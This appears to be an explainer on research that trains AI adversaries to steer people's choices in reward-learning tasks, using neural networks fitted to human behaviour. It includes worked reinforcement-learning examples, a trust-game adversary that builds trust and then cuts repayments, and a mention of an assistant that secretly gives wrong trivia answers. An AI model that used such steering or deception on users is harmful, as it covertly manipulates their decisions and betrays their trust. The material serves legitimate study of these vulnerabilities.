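# Training AI adversaries to steer human learning with learned models of human choice

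## How people learn from rewards, and what it means to steer them

People learn from the results of their choices, so whoever controls those results can influence what they choose next. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained an AI system to do this by controlling when each of two squares on a screen would give a small reward. The system had to assign the same number of rewards to both squares, yet people picked the square it was steering them towards on about 70% of trials, where 50% would mean no preference.

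Steering here means changing a person's later choices, for good or ill, by controlling what they experience. The adversary is the AI system that does the steering, even when its goal is friendly. The target action is the option the adversary's designers want people to prefer. The learner reward is what the person receives for a choice, such as a smiley face worth one cent.

### The bandit task

Psychologists often study learning from reward with a bandit task, named after the "one-armed bandit", an old nickname for the slot machine. Wilson and Collins (2019) describe the general form in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*. A participant makes T choices among K slot machines, each of which has a fixed probability of paying 1 and otherwise pays 0. The participant does not know the probabilities at the start and wants to earn as much as possible. In their running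 example, there are 1,000 trials and two machines, one paying 20% of the time and the other 80%. A participant who always chose the better machine would collect about 800 rewards, compared with about 500 for one who chose at random.

Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, used a two-option version in which participants see only the outcome of the option they chose. What people know about an option therefore depends on how often they have tried it, and a person who gives up on one early may never find out that it has started to give rewards.

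Their version also replaces the machines' fixed odds with a schedule, set beforehand, of whether the left and right options would each give a reward on each trial. Dan and Loewenstein imposed a budget constraint, which requires each option to be assigned rewards on exactly 25 of the 100 trials. Without this constraint, steering would be trivial, because whoever sets the schedule could reward the target action every time and the other option never. According to the psychologist Edward Thorndike's Law of Effect, responses followed by satisfaction tend to recur.

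Because the totals are equal, only the timing of rewards can vary. Roughly 6 × 10^46 schedules satisfy the rule. Choosing among them requires a quantitative model, because the Law of Effect doesn't specify how much a reward changes the next choice or how long the effect lasts.

### Q-learning, with numbers

The standard model is Q-learning. It assumes that a person carries one number for each option, its Q-value, which is a running estimate of how much that option pays. After each choice, the model updates the chosen option's value:

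Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here r is the reward just received, and r − Q is the prediction error, the difference between what the person got and what they expected. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of that difference added to Q at each step. The new estimate equals the latest reward when α is 1 and barely changes from the old estimate when α is near 0. The value of the unchosen option stays the same because the person has received no new information about it.

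A second rule, the softmax, turns values into choices:

P(left) = exp(βQ_left) / [exp(βQ_left) + exp(βQ_right)]

The person is more likely to choose the option with the higher value, but never certain to. The parameter β controls how strongly the values affect the choice. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the option that looks best.

Take a learner with α = 0.5 and β = 3 who starts with both values at zero. Suppose the first three trials go like this:

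| Trial | Choice | Reward | Q_left afterwards | Q_right afterwards | Chance of left next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | Left | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 82% |
| 2 | Left | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 68% |
| 3 | Right | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 32% |

On trial 1 the prediction error is 1 − 0 = 1, and the value of left rises by half of that, to 0.5. On trial 2 the learner expects 0.5 and gets nothing, so the error is −0.5 and the value drops to 0.25. On trial 3 the learner tries right, gets a reward, and now prefers right.

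Suppose that left is the target action and that the schedule must place one reward on the right in these three trials. If the learner goes left on the trial with that reward, the reward counts toward the budget but has no effect on the learner. Trial 3 was a poor place for it, because the learner had a 32% chance of going right and finding it. Trial 2 would have been better, because the learner had just won on the left and the chance of going right was only 18%. On trial 1 it was 50%. If the learner had gone left on trial 3 and found nothing, the chance of left on the next trial would have been 59%, despite the reward on the right.

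Order matters for rewards that people do see, too. Starting from a value of zero and applying the update over and over gives

Q = α·r(latest) + α(1 − α)·r(one before) + α(1 − α)²·r(two before) + …

so with α = 0.5 the latest outcome has a weight of one half, the one before it a quarter, then an eighth. A win followed by a loss leaves the value at 0.25. A loss followed by a win leaves it at 0.5. The sum runs over choices of that option only, so the value of a neglected option stays frozen for as long as the neglect lasts.

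### Where people depart from the model

Q-learning is useful for understanding why timing works. But it is a rather rough model of how real people learn, and recent work has criticized it strongly.

In *Models that learn how humans learn*, Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues (2019) had 101 people press one of two buttons to win snacks. About two thirds of them had depression or bipolar disorder. Healthy participants and those with depression were *less* likely to repeat a choice straight after it was rewarded. Plain Q-learning cannot produce this pattern with any parameter settings, since a reward always raises the value of the option that gave it. The pattern may be partly due to the task, in which even the better button gave a reward at most a quarter of the time.

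A larger study reached a similar conclusion using a different method. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, recorded 862 people choosing among four options whose payoffs, between 1 and 100 points, drifted over 150 trials. The best Q-learning model, which also included forgetting and a tendency to repeat or switch choices regardless of reward, correctly predicted 60.6% of the choices of people whose data had not been used to fit it. A neural network reached 68.3%, and guessing would give 25%. To explain the gap, the researchers made the Q-learning model more flexible. Letting it learn any update formula, while still storing one value per option, raised accuracy only to 60.8%. Letting the update for one option depend on the values of the others raised it to 65.4%. The model matched the network only when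 it could keep a richer memory of past rewards and actions. At least on this task, Q-learning falls short because it stores too little information about the past.

It is still unclear what people do instead. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, reanalysed seven datasets with 594 participants who had to learn which of several responses went with each picture. When there were few pictures, people avoided their earlier mistakes. With six to learn at once, they mostly repeated an old mistake about as readily as they made a new one, which should not happen if each failure lowers the value of that response. Collins explains the results with a fast but limited working memory and a slow habit that strengthens each time a person makes a choice, right or wrong. Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights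 into Human and Animal Learning*, used an AI system to write short programs that fit people's choices in a four-option task. In those programs, the latest reward replaces the old value of the chosen option, while the values of the other options drift toward the recent average reward. The programs predict that the most recent reward draws people back to an option while earlier ones push them to switch, and the researchers found that pattern in the data.

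These accounts differ, but none fits the weights of a half, a quarter and an eighth. A schedule built on those weights could put its rewards in the wrong places for real people. One way around this is to train a neural network to infer the learning rule from records of human choices, instead of writing the rule by hand.

### What a recurrent neural network is

A neural network is a large adjustable formula that multiplies its input numbers by weights and combines them to produce output numbers. A recurrent network also keeps some numbers from one step to the next, which gives it a memory. In the bandit task, it uses the person's last choice and the reward that followed to update its stored numbers, from which it computes the probability of each choice on the next trial. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) point out in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* that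 Q-learning has the same inputs and outputs but updates its stored numbers differently. In Q-learning, a psychologist decides that the stored numbers are values and writes the update rule. In a recurrent network, training produces the rule by adjusting the weights until the predictions match what people did, and nobody decides in advance what the stored numbers represent. Ji-An and colleagues found that networks storing just two to four numbers predicted human choices better than classical models that stored as many. A network trained this way to stand in for people is a learner model.

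### Reinforcement learning from the machine's side

Psychologists borrowed Q-learning from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that also supplies the methods for training the adversary. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment step by step. The state is the information the agent has when it acts, and the reward is a number that scores the result of its action. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state. Training changes the policy to increase the total reward over the whole task.

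In the two-square experiment, the person is the adversary's environment, and the state is the person's history of choices and learner rewards. The adversary's action is to decide, before each choice, which squares would pay. It receives its own training signal, the adversarial reward, whenever the person picks the target action. This reward is separate from the learner reward, so the adversary still receives it when the person picks the target and earns nothing.

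The update rule from the bandit task is too short-sighted for this job. It has no term for the future, and as *Conditioned associations and economic decision biases* explains for a similar task, it needs none, because there a choice has no longer-term consequences: the payoffs on later trials do not depend on it. The adversary's situation is different, since each reward it hands out changes the person it will face on the next trial. The fuller rule, which appears for instance in *Intact reinforcement learning in healthy ageing*, gives a value to each action a in each state s and adds the best value available in the state that comes next, s′:

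Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

A trust game shows what the extra term does. In each round, an investor has 20 units and can hand some over. The experimenter triples that amount and gives it to a trustee, who decides how much to send back. Suppose there are two rounds and the investor hands over 10 in the first, so the trustee receives 30. If the trustee keeps it all, this investor hands over nothing in round two. If the trustee returns half, the investor is reassured and hands over all 20, which becomes 60 for the trustee to keep. Keeping everything gives the larger immediate reward, 30 rather than 15, but once the value of the next state is added, returning half is worth 15 + 60 = 75 and keeping everything is worth 30 + 0 = 30. In the ten-round version that Dezfouli and colleagues ran, an adversary trained to maximise its own earnings repaid generously at first and then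 cut its repayments sharply.

### Steering a learner and persuading someone once

One-off persuasion aims at a single decision. A poster for a lecture succeeds if the student turns up that evening, whether or not the student enjoys the lecture. Dan and Loewenstein give an example of influencing a series of decisions. The organiser of a seminar invites a different guest each week, knows from past years which ones are interesting, and wants the highest total attendance over the year. This aim isn't sinister, but it requires the organiser to think about the order of the guests. An interesting lecture in week two affects who comes in week three, and students who have already stopped coming will miss a good one in week ten.

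A persuader looks for the one message x that maximizes P(target | x). Someone steering a learner wants a high total of P(target | h_t) over all trials t, where h_t is everything the person has experienced up to trial t, including whatever the steerer arranged earlier. So a good move may barely change the present choice, or even make the target less likely now, but make it more likely ten trials later. Steering also doesn't require false claims. For example, every smiley face in the two-square experiment was worth a real cent.

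Steering also relies on the ability to learn from rewards, which is what makes people good at the task. A Q-learner with α = 0 never updates, and one with β = 0 ignores what it has learned. No schedule of rewards could steer either of them, but if both options' values started at zero, they would also collect only about 500 rewards from Wilson and Collins's two machines and never improve with practice. Someone who is still learning can also be drawn back to the other option. In the worked example, a single visible reward on the right cut the chance of choosing left from 68% to 32%.

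*Attractor Inversion*, a 2026 paper, offers some evidence about which part of the learning process the adversary affects. It fits recurrent networks with four stored numbers to people's choices and looks for fixed points, the levels of preference at which one more outcome of a given kind causes no further change. In the bandit task, only the fixed points for unrewarded choices shifted significantly under the adversary. If that is right, much of the steering comes from where a run of unrewarded choices leaves a person's preferences, and less comes from the effect of the rewards. But fixed points are properties of the fitted network, so a shift in them does not by itself show that the people changed in any lasting way.

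## A neural network that predicts a person's next choice

Training an adversary takes many interactions, and running them all with people would be too slow and expensive. Dezfouli and colleagues therefore trained theirs against a learner model, a neural network fitted to records of people doing the same task without an adversary. During training, the adversary can only find weaknesses that the network reproduces, so the method depends heavily on how well the network imitates people.

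### From a history to a prediction

On each trial, the network receives the person's previous action, the learner reward for that action, and the current observation, which is whatever the screen shows. In the bandit task, the two squares always look the same, so the observation adds no information. It matters in a go/no-go task, where people press a key when a common shape appears and don't press it when a rare one does.

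Researchers call the network's stored numbers its hidden state, written x_t for trial t. A softmax turns x_t into a probability for each possible action.

The part that updates the hidden state is a gated recurrent unit, or GRU, a common design for recurrent networks. Each stored number sits in a cell. For each cell, the GRU computes a candidate value c and a gate z between 0 and 1, and moves the stored number part of the way towards the candidate:

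x ← x + z(c − x)

This has the same form as the Q-learning update, Q ← Q + α(r − Q), where α is a constant and the target is always the latest reward. But in a GRU, training determines how z and c depend on the inputs and the other stored numbers. So a cell could change a lot after a loss and hardly at all after a win, or track something other than reward, such as how long the person has stayed with one option.

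The network's weights change only during training. After that, its hidden state changes from trial to trial, and those changes imitate the person's learning. In an earlier snack experiment, Dezfouli and colleagues let networks with frozen weights do the task alone. The networks chose the better button more often than the worse one. Nobody had programmed them to seek rewards; they had learned to do this from people's choices.

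The hidden state x_t can stand for a person's whole learning history because the past affects the network's predictions only through x_t. If two people with different histories lead the network to the same x_t, its predictions for them will be the same from then on, as long as their later experiences are also the same. Each bandit trial has four possible results (left or right, rewarded or not), so there are about 10^60 possible histories of 100 trials, but the adversary can use the handful of numbers in x_t instead of the full history. However, a real person may remember something that those numbers leave out.

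### Fitting the network to people

Training looks for the weights Θ that minimize this loss:

L(Θ) = −Σ_n Σ_t log π_t^n(a_t^n)

Here a_t^n is the action that person n took on trial t, and π_t^n(a_t^n) is the probability the network gave to that action beforehand. An action with a predicted probability of 82% adds 0.20 to the loss, and one with a predicted probability of 18% adds 1.71. A 50% prediction adds 0.69 whichever action the person takes. Confident mistakes therefore add the most to the loss, and the average loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match how often people make each choice.

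The Q-learner in the worked example chose left, left and right. The model assigned those choices probabilities of 50%, 82% and 32%, for a total loss of about 2.03. Assigning 50% to every choice would give 2.08. Three trials provide very little evidence of how good a model is, so researchers add up the loss over thousands.

A flexible network can also memorise accidents in its training data. To guard against this, Dezfouli and colleagues used 10-fold cross-validation. This method splits the data into ten parts, trains on nine, tests on the tenth, and repeats until each part has served as the test. They used it to choose between networks of 3, 5, 8 and 10 cells and to decide when to stop training. Then they trained a final network on all the data. Dezfouli and colleagues list the settings that did best:

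| Task | Training records | Cells | Training iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit, people | 484 people | 10 | 1,100 |
| Go/no-go | 770 people | 8 | 11,600 |
| Trust game | 232 people | 3 | 700 |
| Bandit, simulated | 1,000 Q-learners | 5 | 46,700 |

For the human bandit data, the best network size was the largest one tested, so a bigger network might have predicted better. The networks were kept small to limit covariate shift, the loss of accuracy in situations unlike the training data.

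Each task has one network for everybody, and its inputs don't identify the person. The network can adapt to an individual only through the choices that person has made so far.

### What hand-written models leave out

The snack experiment shows most clearly what a recurrent network can add. Dezfouli and colleagues used a long short-term memory network, an older relative of the GRU, and found that people tended to switch buttons after a reward, but that this tendency weakened as a button gave more rewards. That explains how people could switch after winning and still end up favouring the better button. Healthy participants also became more likely to leave a button the longer they had stayed on it.

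Some people also alternated between the buttons, pressing each about the same number of times before switching. Runs of a single press made up about 17% of all runs among healthy participants, 37% among those with depression and 45% among those with bipolar disorder. The researchers fed each group's network the sequence R, R, R, R, R, R, L, R, L and had it continue the sequence, always using the action it gave the highest probability. Only the networks for the two patient groups kept alternating.

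Plain Q-learning cannot produce this, since it stores only how rewarding each button has been. The researchers wrote a more flexible version that kept several values for each button and tracked past actions over different time spans. It could switch after a reward and alternate single presses to some extent, but it could not produce the longer back-and-forth runs, even with ten values per button. Alternation also appeared in the 2020 bandit model. In one simulation, when the learner model tried one square and got nothing, it tended to go back to the other on the next trial.

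Psychologists can write richer models than Q-learning by hand, such as CATIE (contingent average, trend, inertia and exploration), from *Learning in settings with partial feedback and the wavy recency effect* (2017). Under the contingent average rule, a simulated person finds earlier occasions when the last few outcomes occurred in the same sequence, and picks the option that had the highest average payoff immediately afterward. After a win and then a loss, for example, they would consider only trials that followed a win and then a loss. Under the trend rule, they stay with an option whose payoffs are rising and leave one whose payoffs are falling. Under inertia they repeat their last choice, and under exploration they choose at random.

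CATIE can therefore produce a switch after a reward if rewards have usually come just before disappointments. It can also explain why a rare event sometimes has little effect on choices soon afterwards and a larger effect much later. Eckstein and colleagues found independent support for something like the trend rule. In their four-option task, people were more likely to stay with an option if its latest reward was higher than the one before. Their best Q-learning model did the opposite, because a high earlier reward raises its running average.

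A hand-written model like this needs little data, and anyone can read its rules, but somebody has to think of each rule first. The network learned alternation without being given a rule for it.

### Tiny networks and very large ones

Since 2020, researchers have made these models both much smaller and much larger. Ji-An and colleagues used small networks to see how they work. When a network stores only one or two numbers, researchers can plot how each outcome changes a preference. In a monkey's choices, they found that when an option gave no reward, its value moved towards the value of the other option, rather than towards zero as in standard models of forgetting. With this rule added, Q-learning predicted almost as well as the network.

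A network fitted to one animal needed between 500 and 3,000 trials before it beat the classical models, and few people will complete that many. To reduce the data needed, Ji-An and colleagues trained a large "teacher" network on data from all subjects, then trained a small "student" network for each individual to match the teacher's probabilities. In an example from one mouse, this reduced the number of trials needed from about 3,000 to 350. For people, student networks with 5 to 20 stored numbers did best.

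Fitting a separate network to each person matters because people learn differently. In *Characterizing attractor geometry in human decision making via low-dimensional RNNs*, Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2024) fitted a network with a two-number state to each of 641 people choosing between two slot machines. For some people, a good result on one machine raised their opinion of that machine only. For others, it also lowered their opinion of the other machine by about the same amount, and many people fell in between.

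Eckstein and colleagues also found that the richer memory in their best extension of Q-learning determines how much a given payoff is worth at the moment, so the same 60 points can count for a lot or a little depending on what came before. When this model made its own choices, it repeated an option for 7.5 trials in a row on average, similar to the 6.9 for people. A flexible version of Q-learning without the extra memory averaged only 4.5.

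The largest model of this kind is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They started from the language model Llama 3.1 70B and trained it further on plain English transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, with over 10 million choices by 60,092 people. Only the words that recorded people's responses counted towards the loss. On people who were not in its training data, Centaur's average loss was 0.44 per response, compared with 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for the particular experiments. This means Centaur typically gave about 64% probability to what people really did, while the specialised models gave about 57%. Centaur did better in all but one experiment. It also beat a specialised model on a task with three slot machines, although its training included no three-machine tasks.

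Turning a language model into a chatbot tends to make it worse at predicting people's choices. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested language models on the choices of 208,021 people. They compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions that had gone through post-training, which turns a base model into a useful assistant. The base version predicted people better in almost every comparison. The differences were small but are growing. In the Qwen family, the gap was 0.02 standard deviations for Qwen2 and 0.16 for Qwen3.5. Telling the model a participant's age, nationality and other details made almost no difference. Centaur has also had extra training, yet it predicted people better than its base model did, even on new tasks. So the problem seems to be that companies train assistants to give correct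 and helpful answers, which people often don't give.

### Does good prediction mean the right causes?

A model can predict most of a person's choices and still be useless for training an adversary. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which one of two options pays more often until, without warning, the odds swap. Suppose a model just repeats the person's previous choice with some fixed probability. It will predict most trials correctly, because people who have found the better option usually stay with it. It misses the trials on which they switch, but there are few of them. If the model has to make its own choices, though, it carries on as before after the swap. Rewards don't affect it, so every reward schedule would score equally well when training an adversary.

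An adversary practises on sequences that the model generates, where each simulated choice influences the next. Namazova and colleagues tested whether Centaur could generate such sequences. In a task where the odds swapped, Centaur had predicted choices better than plain Llama. But when it generated the choices itself, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it never switched at all. They compared it with a simulated Q-learner, so this result doesn't directly show a difference from people. However, they found a similar problem with human data from a task where people explore more when they have more choices left. Centaur predicted their choices well but did not reproduce the effect.

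Binz and colleagues had used the same task and reached a more favourable conclusion. In their simulations, Centaur earned about as much as people (54.1 points against 52.8) and explored uncertain options to a similar degree. The two teams measured different things, and a model can match people's average score without matching how their choices change over time. More recently, in *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents developed theories of choice using only Centaur's simulated participants, and those theories could generalize to experiments with real people. This suggests Centaur gets at least some of the important patterns right.

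Other critics object to inferring causes from matching behaviour at all. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) points out that two systems can behave the same way through entirely different mechanisms. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition. Ji-An and colleagues give an example of this kind of mistake. Earlier researchers had concluded from an artificial agent's choices that it planned ahead using a model of its task. A closer look at how each outcome changed its preferences showed that it was doing something more like Bayesian inference, weighing the evidence about which option was currently good.

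*Predicting human decision making in psychological tasks with recurrent neural networks* (Lin, Bouneffouf and Cecchi, 2022) notes that the truest model doesn't always predict best. With limited data, a complicated model with the right structure can predict less accurately than a simpler one that is wrong.

I think these objections are right about explanation, but an adversary needs much less than an explanation.

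The adversary needs the network to predict correctly how the rewards it controls change later choices. The records that Dezfouli and colleagues used are quite good for learning this because nothing about the person influenced the bandit schedules, the rare shapes in the go/no-go task or the repayments in the trust game. The schedules were set before each person started, and the shapes and repayments were random. If people with the same history choose differently after a reward than after no reward, the reward is probably the cause.

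Past choices are harder to interpret, because people make those themselves. Suppose half the people simply like the left square and half like the right. A network will predict that someone who has chosen left three times will choose left again, and it will usually be correct. But an adversary training on that network would find that getting a simulated person to choose left three times makes them keep choosing left. This wouldn't work with a real person, because the three choices only revealed an existing preference. Eckstein and colleagues raise a related concern that some of their networks' advantage over Q-learning might come from recognising types of people, since networks pick up differences between people even when nobody labels them. Their checks suggest that this doesn't explain the main findings, but they could not rule out some contribution.

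More testing on ordinary records may not show whether a model is right about what rewards do, since a habit and a fixed preference can lead to the same prediction. Trying to change people's choices is a more direct test. Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025), in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*, propose comparing models by how well each one works as a tool for shaping behaviour. If a model is wrong about the effects of rewards, a reward schedule designed with it is likely to work poorly on people, however well the model predicted their choices beforehand.

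## Training an adversary against the model

Dezfouli and colleagues searched for reward schedules that steer people by training the adversary, a second neural network, against the learner model, whose weights were frozen. Each reward the adversary assigns can affect every later choice and uses up part of a fixed budget, so the task is a sequential decision problem, which reinforcement learning is designed to solve.

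### What the adversary sees, does and earns

On each trial of the bandit task, the adversary can put a reward on the target, the other square, both or neither. It earns an adversarial reward if the learner then picks the target.

The adversary uses 15 numbers to decide where to put rewards. Ten are the learner model's hidden state, and two are the probabilities the model gives to the two squares. The other three are the trial number and the number of rewards already assigned to each square. The probabilities are redundant, since the model computes them from the hidden state, but the researchers included them to speed up training.

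The trial number matters because a reward can only affect later choices. No choices follow trial 100, so rewarding the target or the non-target square on that trial makes no difference. The adversary has no memory of its own, so its information about a person's past choices comes from the hidden state.

In the trust game the order is different. The investor hands over some money first, and the adversary, playing the trustee, then repays 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Its inputs are the hidden state, the model's predicted probabilities, the investment just made and the round number. Dezfouli and colleagues trained two adversaries on the same learner model and changed only the adversarial reward:

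- The MAX adversary earned its own profit in each round, which is three times the investment minus the repayment.
- The FAIR adversary earned nothing until the last round. It then received a penalty equal to the gap between the two players' total earnings, so totals of 210 and 190 would give −20.

The FAIR adversary has a harder learning problem because a good repayment in round two isn't rewarded until round ten. Its inputs also leave out the running totals, so it has to rely on whatever information about them remains in a hidden state of only three numbers.

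### A toy case with two trials left

For example, suppose the Q-learner with α = 0.5 and β = 3 has just received its first reward, on the target. The target's value is now 0.5 and the other square's is 0, so the learner has an 82% chance of choosing the target. Two trials remain, and the adversary still has one reward to place on each square. Any reward it doesn't place now must go on the last trial.

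| Rewards placed now | Chance of target on last trial | Expected target choices over both trials |
|---|---|---|
| Target only | 89% | 1.71 |
| Both squares | 83% | 1.65 |
| Neither | 70% | 1.52 |
| Non-target only | 65% | 1.46 |

In the top row, the learner has an 82% chance of picking the target and getting the reward. This raises the target's value to 0.75 and the chance of choosing it again to 90%. The learner has an 18% chance of picking the other square and getting nothing, which leaves the chance of choosing the target at 82%. The weighted average of these two chances of choosing the target next is 89%. Placing neither reward does worse, because an unrewarded choice of the target cuts its value to 0.25 and the chance of choosing it again to 68%.

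The best option is therefore to reward the target now and leave the non-target reward for the last trial, where it can't affect any later choice. An adversary that considered only the current trial would rate all four options equally, because the learner has an 82% chance of picking the target now in every case.

In the full task there are 25 non-target rewards to place, and only one can go on the last trial, so the harm each one does earlier also matters. At the start, the learner has a 50% chance of finding a non-target reward, and placing one lowers the expected chance of a target choice on the next trial by 16 percentage points. After one target reward, the learner has only an 18% chance of finding it, and the drop shrinks to 6 points. After two target rewards in a row, the drop is about 2 points. But if an unrewarded target choice follows the first target reward, the drop rises back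 to 11 points. The adversary has to use target rewards to keep the learner's preference for the target strong enough that it is unlikely to find the non-target rewards, and it has only 25 target rewards to use.

### Enforcing the budget

Dezfouli and colleagues built the budget into the task. Once a square has been given 25 rewards, further attempts to put one there have no effect. If a square still needs as many rewards as there are trials left, the task puts one there on every remaining trial. For example, if the adversary had placed no non-target rewards in the first 75 trials, the non-target square would carry a reward on each of the last 25. A learner who tried it even once then would get a reward and might well choose it again.

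Because the rule is built into the task, every session meets the budget exactly, even early in training when the adversary chooses almost at random. A penalty in the adversarial reward for breaking the rule would discourage violations without ruling them out. With the built-in rule, the adversary can still learn to avoid being overruled at a bad time, because its inputs include the rewards already assigned and its own reward is lower in sessions where a long run of forced assignments draws the learner away.

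The go/no-go task has the same kind of rule. Exactly 35 of the 350 stimuli must be no-go shapes, and the adversary controls only when they appear.

### Deep Q-learning

The value of each option is easy to calculate by hand when two trials are left, but with 100 trials, four options on each and a hidden state of ten continuous numbers, there are far too many possibilities to list.

In smaller problems, searching ahead can be enough. Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Lie*, built an AI assistant that secretly tried to lower the scores of three-person trivia teams. In each of 15 rounds, it only had to decide whether to give a right or a wrong answer. To choose, it simulated future rounds using a model that predicted how much the players would trust it after each answer. It could plan to the end of the game when the model was a simple formula. When the model was a neural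 network, the researchers limited the search to five rounds ahead to reduce the computation needed.

For the bandit task and the trust game, Dezfouli and colleagues used deep Q-learning, which trains a network to estimate the values instead of searching for them. In the bandit task, the network takes the 15 numbers and produces a value for each of the four options. Each value estimates the total adversarial reward from that point to the end of the session, like the last column of the table above.

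During training, the adversary plays session after session against the learner model. It usually takes the option with the highest estimated value, but with a small probability ε it takes a random one, so that it also finds out about options that look bad at first. It saves each step in a large memory, called a replay buffer, as a record of the state, the option taken, the adversarial reward and the next state. It then draws records from the buffer at random and adjusts its weights to move Q(s, a) closer to

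r + max Q(s′, a′)

The toy case shows how this works when the adversary rewards only the target. If the learner picks the target, the adversary earns 1 and the next state is worth 0.90, totaling 1.90. If the learner picks the other square, the adversary earns 0 and the next state is worth 0.82. The learner picks the target 82% of the time, so the average is 1.71, the same as in the table. The network learns this number from many samples, without seeing the learner's equations.

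Training depends on several settings, including ε, the size of the buffer and how far the weights move at each update. Dezfouli and colleagues tried 18 combinations and saved each adversary at nine points during training. They ran each of the 162 versions through 2,000 simulated sessions and kept the one with the highest bias. This is sensible, but it favours the adversary that best exploits the learner model, including any errors in how it predicts people's choices.

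### Actor-critic training and the open-loop adversary

The bandit and trust-game adversaries are closed-loop, meaning they react to each person's choices. For the go/no-go task, the researchers deliberately built an open-loop adversary, which doesn't see what the person does. Its only inputs are the trial number and how many stimuli of each kind it has already shown. It outputs the probability that the next shape is a go or no-go, so two people can still get different sequences.

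Because this task has 350 trials, they switched to a method called advantage actor-critic, or A2C. It trains two networks together. The actor chooses the next stimulus, and the critic estimates how much adversarial reward is still to come. In this task, the adversary earns a reward when the learner makes an error, either by pressing the key for a no-go shape or by failing to press it for a go shape. After each step, the method calculates an advantage:

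A = r + V(s′) − V(s)

Here V is the critic's estimate. Suppose the critic predicts 4.0 more errors at some point in the session. The actor shows a no-go shape, the simulated learner wrongly presses the key, and the critic now predicts 3.4 more. The advantage is 1 + 3.4 − 4.0 = 0.4, so training makes the actor slightly more likely to show a no-go shape at that point. If the learner had correctly held back and the new prediction were still 3.4, the advantage would have been −0.6, and training would have made that choice less likely. Over many simulations, the actor becomes more likely to show stimuli that lead to more errors than the critic predicted.

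The training objective also includes a term that rewards the actor for keeping its choices somewhat random, so that it doesn't settle too early on one pattern. The researchers tried two weights for this term, and the smaller one led to more errors in simulation.

The open-loop adversary depends on the learner's behaviour during training, because simulated errors determine its rewards. It learns to arrange stimuli in a way that works well on average, but it can't detect that a particular person has become distracted, or hold back a no-go shape when someone is paying close attention.

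Dan and Loewenstein compared the two approaches in the bandit task, using a simulated Q-learner. They call a schedule static if it is fixed in advance and dynamic if it reacts to the learner. Their best static schedule produced a bias of 64%, and a neural network that chose rewards dynamically reached 70%. Reacting helps because people differ in how they learn, and because even two identical learners will make different choices by chance.

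If the model of the learner is correct, the best closed-loop adversary does at least as well as the best open-loop one, because it can ignore the learner's choices and follow the same fixed schedule. This is not guaranteed if the model is wrong. When Dan and Loewenstein trained a dynamic schedule for CATIE, the hand-written model of trends and recurring patterns, and used it on a Q-learner, the bias was only 52%.

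### Why they didn't train the adversary on people

Dezfouli and colleagues judged it infeasible to train the adversary directly on people, and their selection procedure suggests how many sessions that could take. They tested 162 versions of the bandit adversary 2,000 times each, which comes to 324,000 sessions, or about 32 million choices, not counting training. They paid each participant a flat fee of 40 cents, so running the same tests with people would have cost about $130,000 before any smiley-face bonuses. A more careful design would need fewer sessions, but an untrained adversary would still waste many of them. Each session would also need a new participant, since someone who had already done the task would behave differently.

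Training against a learner model requires people only for the original records and the final test. For the bandit task, Dan and Loewenstein had already published the records. One learner model can also be used to train several adversaries, as in the trust game. Offline reinforcement learning, which learns from the records without a simulator, would also have avoided training the adversary on people. Dezfouli and colleagues preferred a learner model partly because it lets researchers see which predicted response the adversary is exploiting.

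The main risk is covariate shift, since the adversary may create situations that are rare in the records. One remedy is to collect more varied records. In *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024) trained an AI system to divide a shared pool of money among four players in a way that maximised their total earnings. Each player could keep their share or pay some of it back into the pool. The researchers first recorded people playing under many rules for dividing the money, and then trained recurrent networks to imitate them. The training data for these simulated players therefore included responses to both generous and strict treatment before the AI system started practising on them.

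Another remedy is to retrain the learner model on the new data when people don't respond as it predicted, then train a new adversary and try again. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest this and expect it to work in many cases, but they have not shown that it does. Koster and colleagues did one round of this kind, retraining their system on data from their first two experiments before running a third.

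### Running the adversary on a real person

During the experiment, the learner model stops choosing and only keeps track of what the person does. In the bandit task, both networks ran on a server connected to the participant's web browser. Each trial went as follows:

1. The adversary read the learner model's current hidden state, together with the trial number and the rewards used so far, and decided which squares would pay.
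2. The server sent these assignments to the browser.
3. The person picked a square and saw a smiley or sad face, depending on what the adversary had assigned to it.
4. The browser sent the choice back, and the learner model used the choice and its result to update its hidden state.

In training, step 3 would sample the choice from the learner model's probabilities. With a real person, the model receives the person's actual choice, even if it had given that choice a low probability. This prevents one wrong prediction from leading to a sequence of imaginary events, as it can when a model generates a session by itself.

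The weights of both networks stay fixed throughout the session. A closed-loop adversary therefore reacts to the person but learns nothing new about how people respond. If a tactic fails on someone, the adversary will use it again whenever it gets the same inputs.

The go/no-go trials followed each other too quickly for messages to travel to a server and back, so the researchers converted the adversary for that task to JavaScript and ran it in the participant's browser.

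### Opponent shaping among artificial agents

Researchers who study games between AI systems have worked on a similar problem called opponent shaping. An agent that shapes its opponent takes into account that the opponent is learning, and acts so that the opponent learns something useful to the agent.

The usual test is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) uses a version in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. Each player scores −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, that player scores 0 and the other scores −3. Ordinary learning agents, which treat the opponent as a fixed part of the world, usually end up defecting against each other.

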